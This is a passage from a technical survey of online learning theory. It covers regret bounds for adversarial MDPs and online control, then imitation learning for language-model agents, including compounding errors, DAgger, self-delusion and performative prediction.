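The identity uses each policy's long-run average immediately, but the agent's current state still depends on the policies it followed earlier. The proof therefore also has to bound the effect of this lag.

It assumes that the MDP *mixes*, meaning that the effect of the starting distribution over states fades under every policy. The *mixing time* $\tau$ is a number such that, if two copies of the process start from different distributions and run the same policy, the difference between their distributions is multiplied by at most $e^{-1/\tau}$ at each step, whatever the policy. For the noisy opponent the factor is 0.8, so $\tau$ is about 4.5. Unlike ergodicity, mixing doesn't require any policy to keep visiting every state.

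Hedge also changes slowly. With $A$ actions, its probabilities at step $t$ move by at most $\sqrt{\ln A/t}$. The policy from $k$ steps ago therefore differs from the current one by at most about $2k\sqrt{\ln A/t}$, and the effect of that difference on the present state has faded to $e^{-k/\tau}$ of its size. Adding up over $k$ gives at most $2\tau^2\sqrt{\ln A/t}$ for the lag at step $t$, and adding up over all steps gives $4\tau^2\sqrt{T\ln A}$. The long-run values within a state vary by at most $3\tau$, so Hedge's own regret is at most $3\tau\sqrt{T\ln A}$. Together with a small starting cost, the regret is at most

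$$4\tau^2\sqrt{T\ln A} + 3\tau\sqrt{T\ln A} + 4\tau.$$

The first and last terms follow the analysis that Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009) gave in *Online Markov Decision Processes*, which halves the first term of the 2004 bound. (The 2009 paper also reduces the middle term to $\sqrt{3\tau T\ln A}$, but it does so by assuming that Hedge's regret grows with the square root of the range of the rewards. It grows with the range itself, so the 2004 term is the safe one.)

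Over a million rounds against the noisy opponent, MDP-E's regret is at most 0.078 of the reward range per round, or 0.31 points. Constant cooperation averages 2.7 points, so MDP-E averages at least 2.39. Constant defection averages 1.3. The bound would be the same with a billion states, but it is sensitive to the mixing time and would be 0.36 of the range with $\tau = 10$.

This rate is consistent with Feng and Loh's lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$ for adversaries who remember one action, because MDP-E's learner sees what every action would have earned in every other state, and their adversary hides that information.

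Deterministic processes need not mix, so the starting state can have a permanent effect. For example, against exact tit-for-tat, a policy of copying the announced move repeats whichever move came first. *Learning in Online MDPs* (2021) handles known deterministic transitions with a follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithm that rarely switches policies. At each switch, the algorithm calculates which state the new policy would be in if it had been followed from the start, then catches up with it. Catching up takes a bounded number of steps and there are only about $\sqrt T$ switches, so the regret is again of order $\sqrt T$.

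### Hidden rewards and unknown transitions

Even-Dar and colleagues left open what happens if the learner sees only the reward it receives. Most later work divides time into $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, in an MDP with $S$ states. As in EXP3, the learner can divide each observed loss by the probability of observing it. Here that is the probability of reaching the state and taking the action there, which the learner can calculate if it knows the transitions. In 2013, Zimin and Neu achieved regret of order $\sqrt{HSAK}$, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors, according to *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026).

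If the transitions are fixed but unknown, the learner must also estimate them, and no learner can guarantee regret below order $H\sqrt{SAK}$. Rosenberg and Mansour (2019), in *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes*, reached $HS\sqrt{AK}$ with full information about the losses, and Jin and colleagues matched it under bandit feedback in 2020. With 10 steps per episode, 100 states, two actions and a million episodes, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the optimal regret with known transitions is about 45,000. With unknown transitions, the lower bound is 141,000 and the upper bound is 1.4 million.

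Under bandit feedback, the extra factor of $\sqrt S$ remained for six years, until *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) obtained the optimal dependence on $S$ in November. The paper also obtains the optimal $\sqrt K$ rate for *linear MDPs*, which describe large state spaces by a limited number of known features. Efficient algorithms for linear MDPs had only achieved $K^{3/4}$ until October, when *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (2026) gave a polynomial-time method with the $\sqrt K$ rate.

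These rates depend on the division into episodes. A bandit problem with switching costs is an MDP with known transitions whose state is the previous action. Its regret still grows as $T^{2/3}$, because the process never restarts and a policy of repeating the previous action never mixes. Restarting every $H$ steps prevents any action from affecting a later episode.

### Steering against arbitrary disturbances

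Engineers often control quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature or speed. In a *linear dynamical system*, the state $x_t$ changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the control, $w_t$ is a disturbance, and $A$ and $B$ are now known matrices. Classical control theory usually treats the disturbances as random noise. Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019), in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, let an adversary choose them, within a fixed bound, along with a convex cost function of the state and control at each step. They compare the learner with the best linear controller $u_t = -Kx_t$, where the matrix $K$ must keep the system stable.

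Consider a room that loses half of any deviation from its target temperature every hour:

$$x_{t+1} = \tfrac12 x_t + u_t + w_t.$$

If a burst of heat raises the temperature by one degree, half a degree of that increase remains after one hour and a quarter of a degree after two. Less than 0.1% remains after 10 hours, and less than a millionth after 20. An action's effects never disappear completely, but the learner can ignore all but its recent actions.

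Fading memory alone isn't enough, because the cost is generally not convex in the controller. Suppose the room starts on target and the first three disturbances are 1, 0 and −¼. Under the controller $u_t = -kx_t$ the deviation is then

$$x_4 = (\tfrac12 - k)^2 - \tfrac14.$$

The room is exactly at the target temperature when $k=0$ or $k=1$, but a quarter of a degree off when $k=½$. A learner that improves its controller by small adjustments could get stuck between two good controllers.

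Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by making the control a weighted sum of past disturbances, for instance $u_t = m_1 w_{t-1} + m_2 w_{t-2}$. The learner can always work out the last disturbance by subtracting the predicted temperature from the actual one. In the same example the deviation becomes

$$x_4 = \tfrac12 m_1 + m_2,$$

which is linear in the weights. Any convex cost of the temperature is therefore convex in the weights too. If the system isn't stable by itself, the learner adds a fixed controller that stabilizes it.

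Switching to these *disturbance-action policies* loses little, because a linear controller also reacts to past disturbances through the temperature, which is the sum of what remains of them. The controller with $k=¼$ is therefore the same as one that applies weights $-\frac14, -\frac1{16}, -\frac1{64}$ and so on to past disturbances, starting with the most recent. Because the weights shrink quickly, a short list of them approximates the controller closely.

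The learner can now use *online convex optimization*, which extends prediction with expert advice to a continuous range of choices with convex losses. At each step it calculates the loss it would have had if it had used the current weights throughout the recent past, then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. The actual temperature lags behind the calculated one, as the state did in MDP-E. Suppose there is one weight, it moves by at most 0.01 per step, and disturbances are at most 1. A control from $k$ steps ago was off by at most $0.01k$, and only $2^{-k}$ of that error remains, so the temperature is off by at most 0.02 degrees. Over $T = 10{,}000$ steps, these errors total at most 200 degrees, or $2\sqrt T$.

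The resulting regret is of order $\sqrt T\log T$. The logarithm comes from the number of past steps the learner must consider, and the constant is larger for systems that settle more slowly. Playing in blocks under bandit feedback would give a worse regret, of order $T^{2/3}$, but here the learner knows the dynamics and sees the entire cost function, so it can change its policy slightly at every step without waiting for the effects.

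*Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) proves that regret of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable even for systems whose state is a single number. The proof uses random costs, much like the fair coin that no forecaster can predict better than chance. As in prediction, lower regret is possible when the costs are easier. *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) achieves logarithmic regret when the costs are known quadratic functions.

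The strongest recent result again allows a list of arbitrary experts. Xu (2026), in *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking*, calculates the path the system would have taken under each benchmark policy. A master algorithm selects or averages these paths, and a separate controller steers the system toward the resulting path. For $N$ policies, which may be nonlinear or use the whole history, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, the same as Hedge's. The paths must stay within a bounded distance of each other, and the loss from moving between them must be bounded, which rules out traps. For disturbance-based controllers, the method achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$, which Xu proves optimal in $T$.

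In *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control*, Hebbar, Hutchinson and colleagues (2026) compare the learner with a different benchmark, the best steady state that a linear rule plus a constant can maintain. Their perturbed-leader algorithm keeps each policy for a batch of steps so that the system stays stable, and its regret is of order $\sqrt T$.

### When the adversary also chooses the transitions

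So far the adversary could change the rewards or disturb the system, but not change what an action does. In 2013, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues removed that restriction in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*. Their adversary picks new transition probabilities for every step and reveals them afterward.

Fast mixing is still enough for a strong guarantee. If every transition rule available to the adversary mixes under every policy, the regret against the best of $N$ policies is at most

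$$(4+2\tau^2)\sqrt{T\ln N} + \ln N.$$

The algorithm is a version of Hedge that usually keeps its current policy. With 16 policies and a million steps, it switches at most 1,665 times on average, so the effects of each old policy have time to fade. But it stores a weight for every policy, which makes it practical only for short lists of policies.

Without mixing, an efficient algorithm probably doesn't exist. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show this with a road that has two parallel tracks and $n$ junctions. In each round the adversary chooses which junctions to open. The traveler can change tracks only at open junctions, and at the end one track is free and the other has a toll of 1. A policy is a set of junctions where the traveler changes tracks whenever possible. The traveler ends on the second track exactly when an odd number of these junctions are open.

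Suppose the adversary opens junctions at random and has a secret set of junctions that leads to the free track in 90% of rounds. Any other set leads there only half the time, even if it differs from the secret one by a single junction. To achieve low regret, the traveler must therefore solve *learning parity with noise*. The fastest known algorithm for this problem takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, and cryptographers have designed encryption schemes that rely on its difficulty.

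The traveler has enough data, since each revealed round shows how every set would have done. With 100 junctions and 10,000 rounds, Hedge would have a regret of at most 589, but it would need $2^{100}$ weights. The obstacle is computational and rests on a widely believed conjecture. Even-Dar and colleagues claimed in 2004 to have proved a similar problem NP-hard, but later retracted the claim. In an earlier version of the 2013 paper, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári (2013) point out that the proof assumed the learner commits to a complete deterministic policy before seeing the state, which learners don't have to do.

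### A lock that relabels its rooms

If the adversary doesn't reveal the transitions, unlimited computing power won't help either. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* with a version of a combination lock. Each episode leads through $H$ layers with two rooms each, labeled 0 and 1. In every episode, the adversary randomly picks one room in each layer to be on the right path. In that room, the correct action is a secret digit if the label is 0 and the opposite digit if it is 1. One wrong action takes the learner off the path for the rest of the episode.

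The labels look like coin tosses whether or not the learner is on the path. Its only evidence comes at the end, where staying on the path slightly raises the chance of a reward. Each episode therefore tests one of $2^H$ codes, as in a bandit problem with $2^H$ actions, and the regret is at least of order

$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H K},\; K\}.$$

For $H = 20$, it grows in proportion to the number of episodes for roughly the first million.

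If the labels were fixed, the learner could learn where each action leads. Twenty layers with two rooms per layer and two actions per room have only 80 transitions. Redrawing the labels makes this knowledge useless, even though one fixed policy stays on the path in every episode.

In both the noisy road and the relabeled lock, the learner must find a hidden string and gets no credit for a nearly correct guess, so it can't find the string one digit at a time. On the road, it can check any candidate against each round, but there are too many to check them all, whereas in the lock it can test only one candidate per episode.

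Showing the learner the lock's transitions after an episode would reveal the whole code, because both actions lead to the same place in a room off the path. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) proves more generally that seeing the transition probabilities is enough to avoid exponential regret, even under bandit feedback on the losses, although the computational obstacle remains.

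Limiting how much the transitions change also helps. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, 2023) proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt T + C$, up to logarithmic factors, where $C$ measures how adversarial the transitions are over the whole game. The bound matches the usual $\sqrt T$ rate as long as $C$ is no larger than about $\sqrt T$, and becomes trivial as $C$ approaches $T$.

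### A lower target against unseen opponents

Tian and colleagues' lock can also be written as a game, because an opponent with four actions per step can produce all of the lock's transitions. A learner who doesn't see the opponent's moves therefore can't compete with the best fixed policy. Tian and colleagues instead compare the learner's reward with the game's *minimax value*, which is what the learner could secure against the strongest possible opponent. Their algorithm's regret against this lower target is of order $K^{2/3}$.

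Like MDP-E, the algorithm runs a separate learner in each state, but the values it passes between states can become outdated. Suppose an opponent causes no loss at some state for 990,000 episodes and a loss of 1 in each of the next 10,000. A running average of the losses rises only to 0.01, so the learners at earlier states receive almost the same value as before. Giving recent episodes more weight shortens the delay but makes the estimates noisier.

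In November, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) achieved regret of order $\sqrt K$ by also keeping weights on complete sets of predictions for all states, in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*. Their benchmark, introduced in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026), is stricter than the minimax value because it is based only on the strategies the opponent actually used in each state. If the opponent never changes its policy, the benchmark is the best response to that policy. The new algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and it is still unknown whether an efficient one can match its rate.

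## Sequence models used as agents

A language model learns to predict the next word in documents that people wrote. Developers now use such models as agents that search code, run programs and fix bugs over dozens of steps. One way to turn a predictor into an agent is *imitation learning*. The model trains on recordings of a teacher (a person, a planning program or a stronger model) doing the task. It then takes the actions it predicts the teacher would take.

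When a model trains on recordings of a teacher, its predictions don't affect what comes next. If it guesses the teacher's action wrong at step 12, step 13 of the recording still follows from what the teacher did. Once the model acts for itself, its actions affect what it sees next, so its mistakes can lead to situations that the teacher never faced. Its error rate on the recordings doesn't cover those situations.

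### How one mistake becomes many

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these errors can compound, so the regret bound grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. Let $e$ be the probability that the model's action differs from the teacher's, averaged over the steps of the teacher's runs.

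Now imagine the model and the teacher doing the same task side by side. Until their actions first differ, they share the same history, so the model is still in a situation like those in the recordings. The probability that they differ at some point is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, which is $Te$. If they never differ, the model's cost equals the teacher's. If they do, the model pays at most 1 more in each of the $T$ steps. Therefore

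$$\text{model's cost} \le \text{teacher's cost} + T \cdot Te = \text{teacher's cost} + T^2 e.$$

For $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the model departs from the teacher in at most 10% of runs and loses at most 100 in each of those, so its expected extra loss is at most 10. If errors did not compound, this bound would be $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$.

The bound is tight, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In the worst case, all the risk falls on the first step. Over 100 steps, a model that gets the first step wrong 10% of the time and every other step right has an average error of 0.001. If a wrong first step leads to a cost of 1 at every step, and the teacher's cost is zero, the model's expected cost is exactly 10. If instead every step carries a 0.1% risk of error, and an error leads to a cost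 of 1 at that step and every later one, the expected cost is about 4.9.

Errors can compound even if nothing outside the model reacts to its output. Suppose a model has to write the same binary digit 100 times by copying the previous one, with an error rate of 0.1%. If it is given the correct previous digit each time, it writes 0.1 wrong digits on average. If it reads its own output instead, one copying error makes the following digits wrong until a second error reverses it, and the average rises to 4.7. This matches a formula by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues quote.

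### Labels on the learner's own histories

Ross and colleagues' remedy is *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation. The first model trains on the teacher's runs as usual. It then performs the task itself, and the teacher labels every situation the model reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. A new model trains on all the data so far, including these labels, and the cycle repeats.

Ross and colleagues analyze this as prediction with expert advice, where each cycle is one round and the experts are the candidate policies. The loss of policy $\pi$ in round $i$, written $\ell_i(\pi)$, is how often $\pi$ would disagree with the teacher on histories that the current policy $\pi_i$ produced. The labels make it possible to calculate this loss for every candidate, so the learner has full information. After $N$ rounds, a master algorithm with low regret guarantees

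$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi_i) \le \min_\pi \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi) + \gamma_N,$$

where $\gamma_N$ tends to zero.

Each term on the left measures a policy on the histories it produced itself, which is what matters when the model acts. So if some candidate agrees well with all the labels, at least one of the policies $\pi_i$ must agree well with the teacher on the histories that policy produced. External regret is sufficient here because the candidate on the right only has to fit the labels, regardless of what histories it would have produced.

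DAgger chooses the policy that best fits all the data so far, a strategy called follow-the-leader. This strategy can fail badly when losses alternate, but it has low regret when the loss is strongly convex, as Ross and colleagues assume. The number of rounds needed is then roughly proportional to $T$.

The last step is to bound the extra cost that disagreement with the teacher can cause. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterward. Suppose the model acts for the first $t$ steps and the teacher acts for the rest. Raising $t$ by one replaces one of the teacher's actions with the model's, which adds at most $u$ times the probability that they disagree at that step. Over all $T$ steps, the extra cost is at most $uTe$, where $e$ is now the error rate on the model's own histories.

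With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, this bound is 0.1 if a mistake adds at most 1 to the total loss, and 0.5 if it adds at most 5. But if one mistake can ruin the whole run, $u$ is 100 and the bound is 10 again. DAgger therefore helps most when the teacher can recover quickly from the model's mistakes. The same value of $e$ may be harder to reach than in plain imitation, because the model must agree with the teacher in a wider range of situations.

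Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. More recordings of a human driver didn't help plain imitation, because the laps were all similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In a Super Mario game, the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles. Its teacher always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed how to get unstuck.

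### When plain imitation is enough

The $T^2e$ bound uses only the error rate per step, but training on complete runs can limit the fraction of runs in which the model makes any mistake. Suppose one of 1,000 deterministic candidate policies matches the teacher exactly. A candidate that departs from the teacher in a fraction $q$ of runs agrees with all $n$ recordings with probability at most $(1-q)^n \le \exp(-qn)$. With 10,000 recordings, the chance that any candidate with $q$ above 0.12% agrees with all of them is less than 1%.

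A model that departs from the teacher in 0.12% of its 100-step runs has an expected extra cost of at most 0.12. In the older analysis, 0.12% would be a bound on the error per step, and multiplying it by $T^2$ would give a bound of 12.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a general version for policies trained with log loss, the usual loss for language models. Adding up the log loss over a run gives the negative logarithm of the probability of all the teacher's actions in it, so the training favors policies that make entire runs likely. For a deterministic teacher, the extra cost is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

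$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. In the example this is 0.98 at 99% confidence. If each step's reward is at most 1, then $R$ is at most $T$, so the bound grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$.

This result assumes that one of the candidates matches the teacher. If none does, the error can again be as large as $T^2$ times the mismatch per step, depending on how one measures the mismatch. Each candidate must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With a separate rule for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the extra factor returns. If the teacher acts at random, the error generally shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$.

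Foster and colleagues prove that, under the theorem's assumptions, labels on the learner's own histories can't improve the bound for every class of policies. Such labels can still help in particular cases, for instance when the teacher's first action is hard to copy but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step.

In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task after the researchers scaled the rewards to keep the total constant. It did grow in a text task where the model had to close open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues explain that longer sequences required a more complex policy.

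### Actions on a continuous scale

A model that chooses among a few words or buttons can often match its teacher exactly, but a robot that copies a steering angle will almost always be slightly off. The robot therefore departs from the teacher in practically every run, which makes a bound on the probability of departure useless in its case.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that small errors can then grow exponentially. For any imitator of a simple kind, there is a system in which its error after $H$ steps is at least of order

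$$1.05^H \times \text{the error achievable on the teacher's runs},$$

up to a fixed ceiling. The factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. This happens even though disturbances in the system die out quickly, both without any control and under the teacher's control.

This happens because the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. In the earlier example, the room loses half of any temperature deviation every hour, and the teacher always applies a correction equal and opposite to the deviation. The next deviation is then half as large, in the opposite direction. In a second room where the controls work in reverse, the same correction multiplies the deviation by 1.5 every hour, so a deviation of a thousandth of a degree grows to 3.3 degrees in 20 hours.

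In the proof, the learner is in one of two systems of this kind, each with its own teacher, and it can't tell which from the recordings. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but wouldn't copy the teacher. A learner that copies the teacher well makes one of the two systems unstable.

The theorem covers imitators whose actions vary smoothly with the current state, apart from random noise that doesn't depend on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that more complex policies can avoid the problem in their example. In simulations, plain imitation had the fastest-growing error. A diffusion policy, which uses a more flexible random model of the teacher's actions, did better, and planning four or eight actions at a time improved it further. But over long runs, all of these did worse than applying no control.

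Plain imitation also works if the teacher's runs cover a wide enough range of situations. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in error. These results don't carry over directly to language models, whose outputs are discrete.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

A model can also go wrong because the teacher knew something that the recordings leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. The teacher knows where it is and always opens that box, but the recordings show only which box the teacher opened and what was in it.

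A model trained on these recordings correctly predicts that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to act, it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it treats its own choice like a choice in the recordings, it becomes certain that box 1 contains the prize, although the true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

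The mistake is in how the model updates its beliefs. Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize, $a$ the box that the model opens and $o$ what it finds. When the model observes the teacher, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The middle factor, $P(a\mid\theta)$, is the evidence from the teacher's choice. The model made its own choice without knowing $\theta$, so that choice is no evidence about $\theta$, and the factor has to go:

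$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks the action as an *intervention*, meaning that the agent set it independently of its usual causes. Before opening box 1, the model still assigns probability ½ to each location, and therefore to finding a prize in box 1. If it finds a frog, it correctly infers that the prize is in box 2.

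Over many rounds, a deluded model can become more confident as it fails. In Ortega and colleagues' example with five slot machines, the teacher picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. If the model picks a machine and gets nothing, its own choice counts as 6-to-1 evidence that the machine is the best one and the failure counts as only 3-to-1 evidence against, so the model's odds that this machine is the best one double.

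Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. The model that treated its actions as evidence settled on the wrong machine in two of three runs. The model that treated them as interventions, a method equivalent to Thompson sampling, ended up favoring the best machine in all three.

The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues also treat their own actions as evidence. This makes sense when another agent is similar to them and so tends to make similar choices. In the box example, the prize's location influenced the teacher's choice but not the model's, so the model's choice is not evidence of where the prize is.

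*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a related problem, *predictor-policy incoherence*, which also affects Kim and Lee's AIQI. If most players in the recordings started a good plan but failed to finish it, the model avoids the plan even if it could finish it every time.

To prevent self-delusion, Ortega and colleagues let the model act during training and have a teacher who knows the hidden facts label what it should have done. This resembles DAgger, which adds little if the model already predicts the teacher perfectly. Self-delusion is a different problem because a larger model or dataset doesn't remove it. Avoiding it using recordings alone was an open problem in 2021. Self-delusion has little effect when the observations reveal most of what the teacher knew.

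### Forecasts that change their own data

Retraining on new data is a common response when a model's predictions change what people do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines when repeated retraining converges.

Suppose a bank forecasts what percentage of a group of applicants will default on their loans. If it forecasts 50%, it charges them the usual interest rate and 70% default. For every percentage point that the forecast exceeds 50%, the bank charges a higher rate, which raises the default rate by 0.2 points. After observing 70% default, the bank retrains its model and forecasts 70%, but 74% default. It retrains again and forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. Further retraining moves both figures toward 75%, where the forecast is accurate and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast *performatively stable*.

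The expected squared error is smallest for a forecast of 83%, which would raise the default rate to 77% and make defaults easier to predict. The error would be 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable forecast. Perdomo and colleagues call the 83% forecast *performatively optimal*. The difference between the two forecasts parallels that between the two kinds of regret. A stable forecast is the best one for the data it produces, while an optimal forecast also accounts for how a different forecast would change the data.

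Retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much the data change when the model's parameters change, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change with the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the loan example, each round shrinks that distance to a fifth of what it was.

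If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever a navigation service puts the probability of congestion at 50% or more, and fill it up otherwise. After a forecast of 0%, drivers fill the road, so the next forecast is 100%. Drivers then avoid the road, and the forecast returns to 0%. No forecast is stable because the outcome jumps at 50% instead of varying continuously with the forecast.

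A similar problem arises when a language model's output becomes part of later training data. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining on such text only confirms the model's delusions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a later proof that repeated retraining of generative models converges if the data contain a small enough amount of text or images from earlier models. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports results for language models that are consistent with this theory.

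### Evidence from language-model agents

A language model's next action depends on its history, including its own earlier output, so an early mistake can affect every later step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examines this with a task that requires no planning, in which the model looks up numbers and keeps a running total. Models made more errors when their history contained their own earlier errors, an effect the paper calls *self-conditioning*.

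Showing the model only the most recent steps improved its performance, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on older information. Prompting it to check its own work did not fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), self-conditioning occurs regardless of model size but disappears when models reason at length before answering.

The $T^2e$ argument explains part of this effect, because a mistake leads to histories unlike the training data. Self-delusion may explain another part. Human text with several errors is likely to contain more, so a good predictor should expect them. But that expectation is misplaced when the predictor made the errors itself. Long histories also reduce accuracy, even when the extra text is blank, so a decline late in a run doesn't prove that errors are compounding.

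In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the change in data directly in agents that fix software bugs. They converted the runs of a student model and its teacher into numerical vectors and found that the student's histories moved further from the teacher's as a run went on.

In their training method, the student starts each run, and the teacher takes over at a random point within the first 30 turns. In one run, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without success, and the teacher then found and fixed it. The student trains only on the teacher's part of the runs that passed the software's tests. The method doesn't have DAgger's guarantee, since the teacher also produces part of the history, but finishing each run makes it possible to test the result.

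On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the student with 7 billion parameters solved 14% more problems than it did when trained by plain imitation, and the student with 32 billion solved 13% more. Training students to repeat their own runs could make them worse, even when all the runs were successful. Some of those runs contained long loops in which the student kept reading the same files. The benefit therefore comes from combining the student's histories with the teacher's actions.

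Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, tested a version closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acts, and the teacher also labels the turn with its own choice. The student acts more often as training progresses. They compared this method with three others:

| Training method | Who produces the histories | Feedback |
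|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Teacher | Teacher's action at every turn |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Success or failure of the whole run |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Teacher's probabilities for the student's words |
| DAgger | Both, increasingly the student | Teacher's action at every turn |

Reinforcement learning solves the problem of unfamiliar histories without a teacher, and it rewards results rather than how closely the student copies someone else's actions. But the student learns only whether the whole run succeeded, much like the agent trying codes on a lock. Distillation gives feedback at every turn, but a weak student's early runs often fail, so much of the teacher's feedback is on situations where the run can no longer succeed. In DAgger, the teacher takes some of the turns, which keeps more of the early runs on track.

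With DAgger, students with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 23.4% and 26.2% for distillation, the best of the other methods. On 100 problems held out from the training collection, DAgger's lead was three problems for the larger student and one for the smaller. These results support training on the student's own histories, but they don't test whether the error from plain imitation grows as $T^2$. Testing that would require comparing the same agents on tasks of different lengths.
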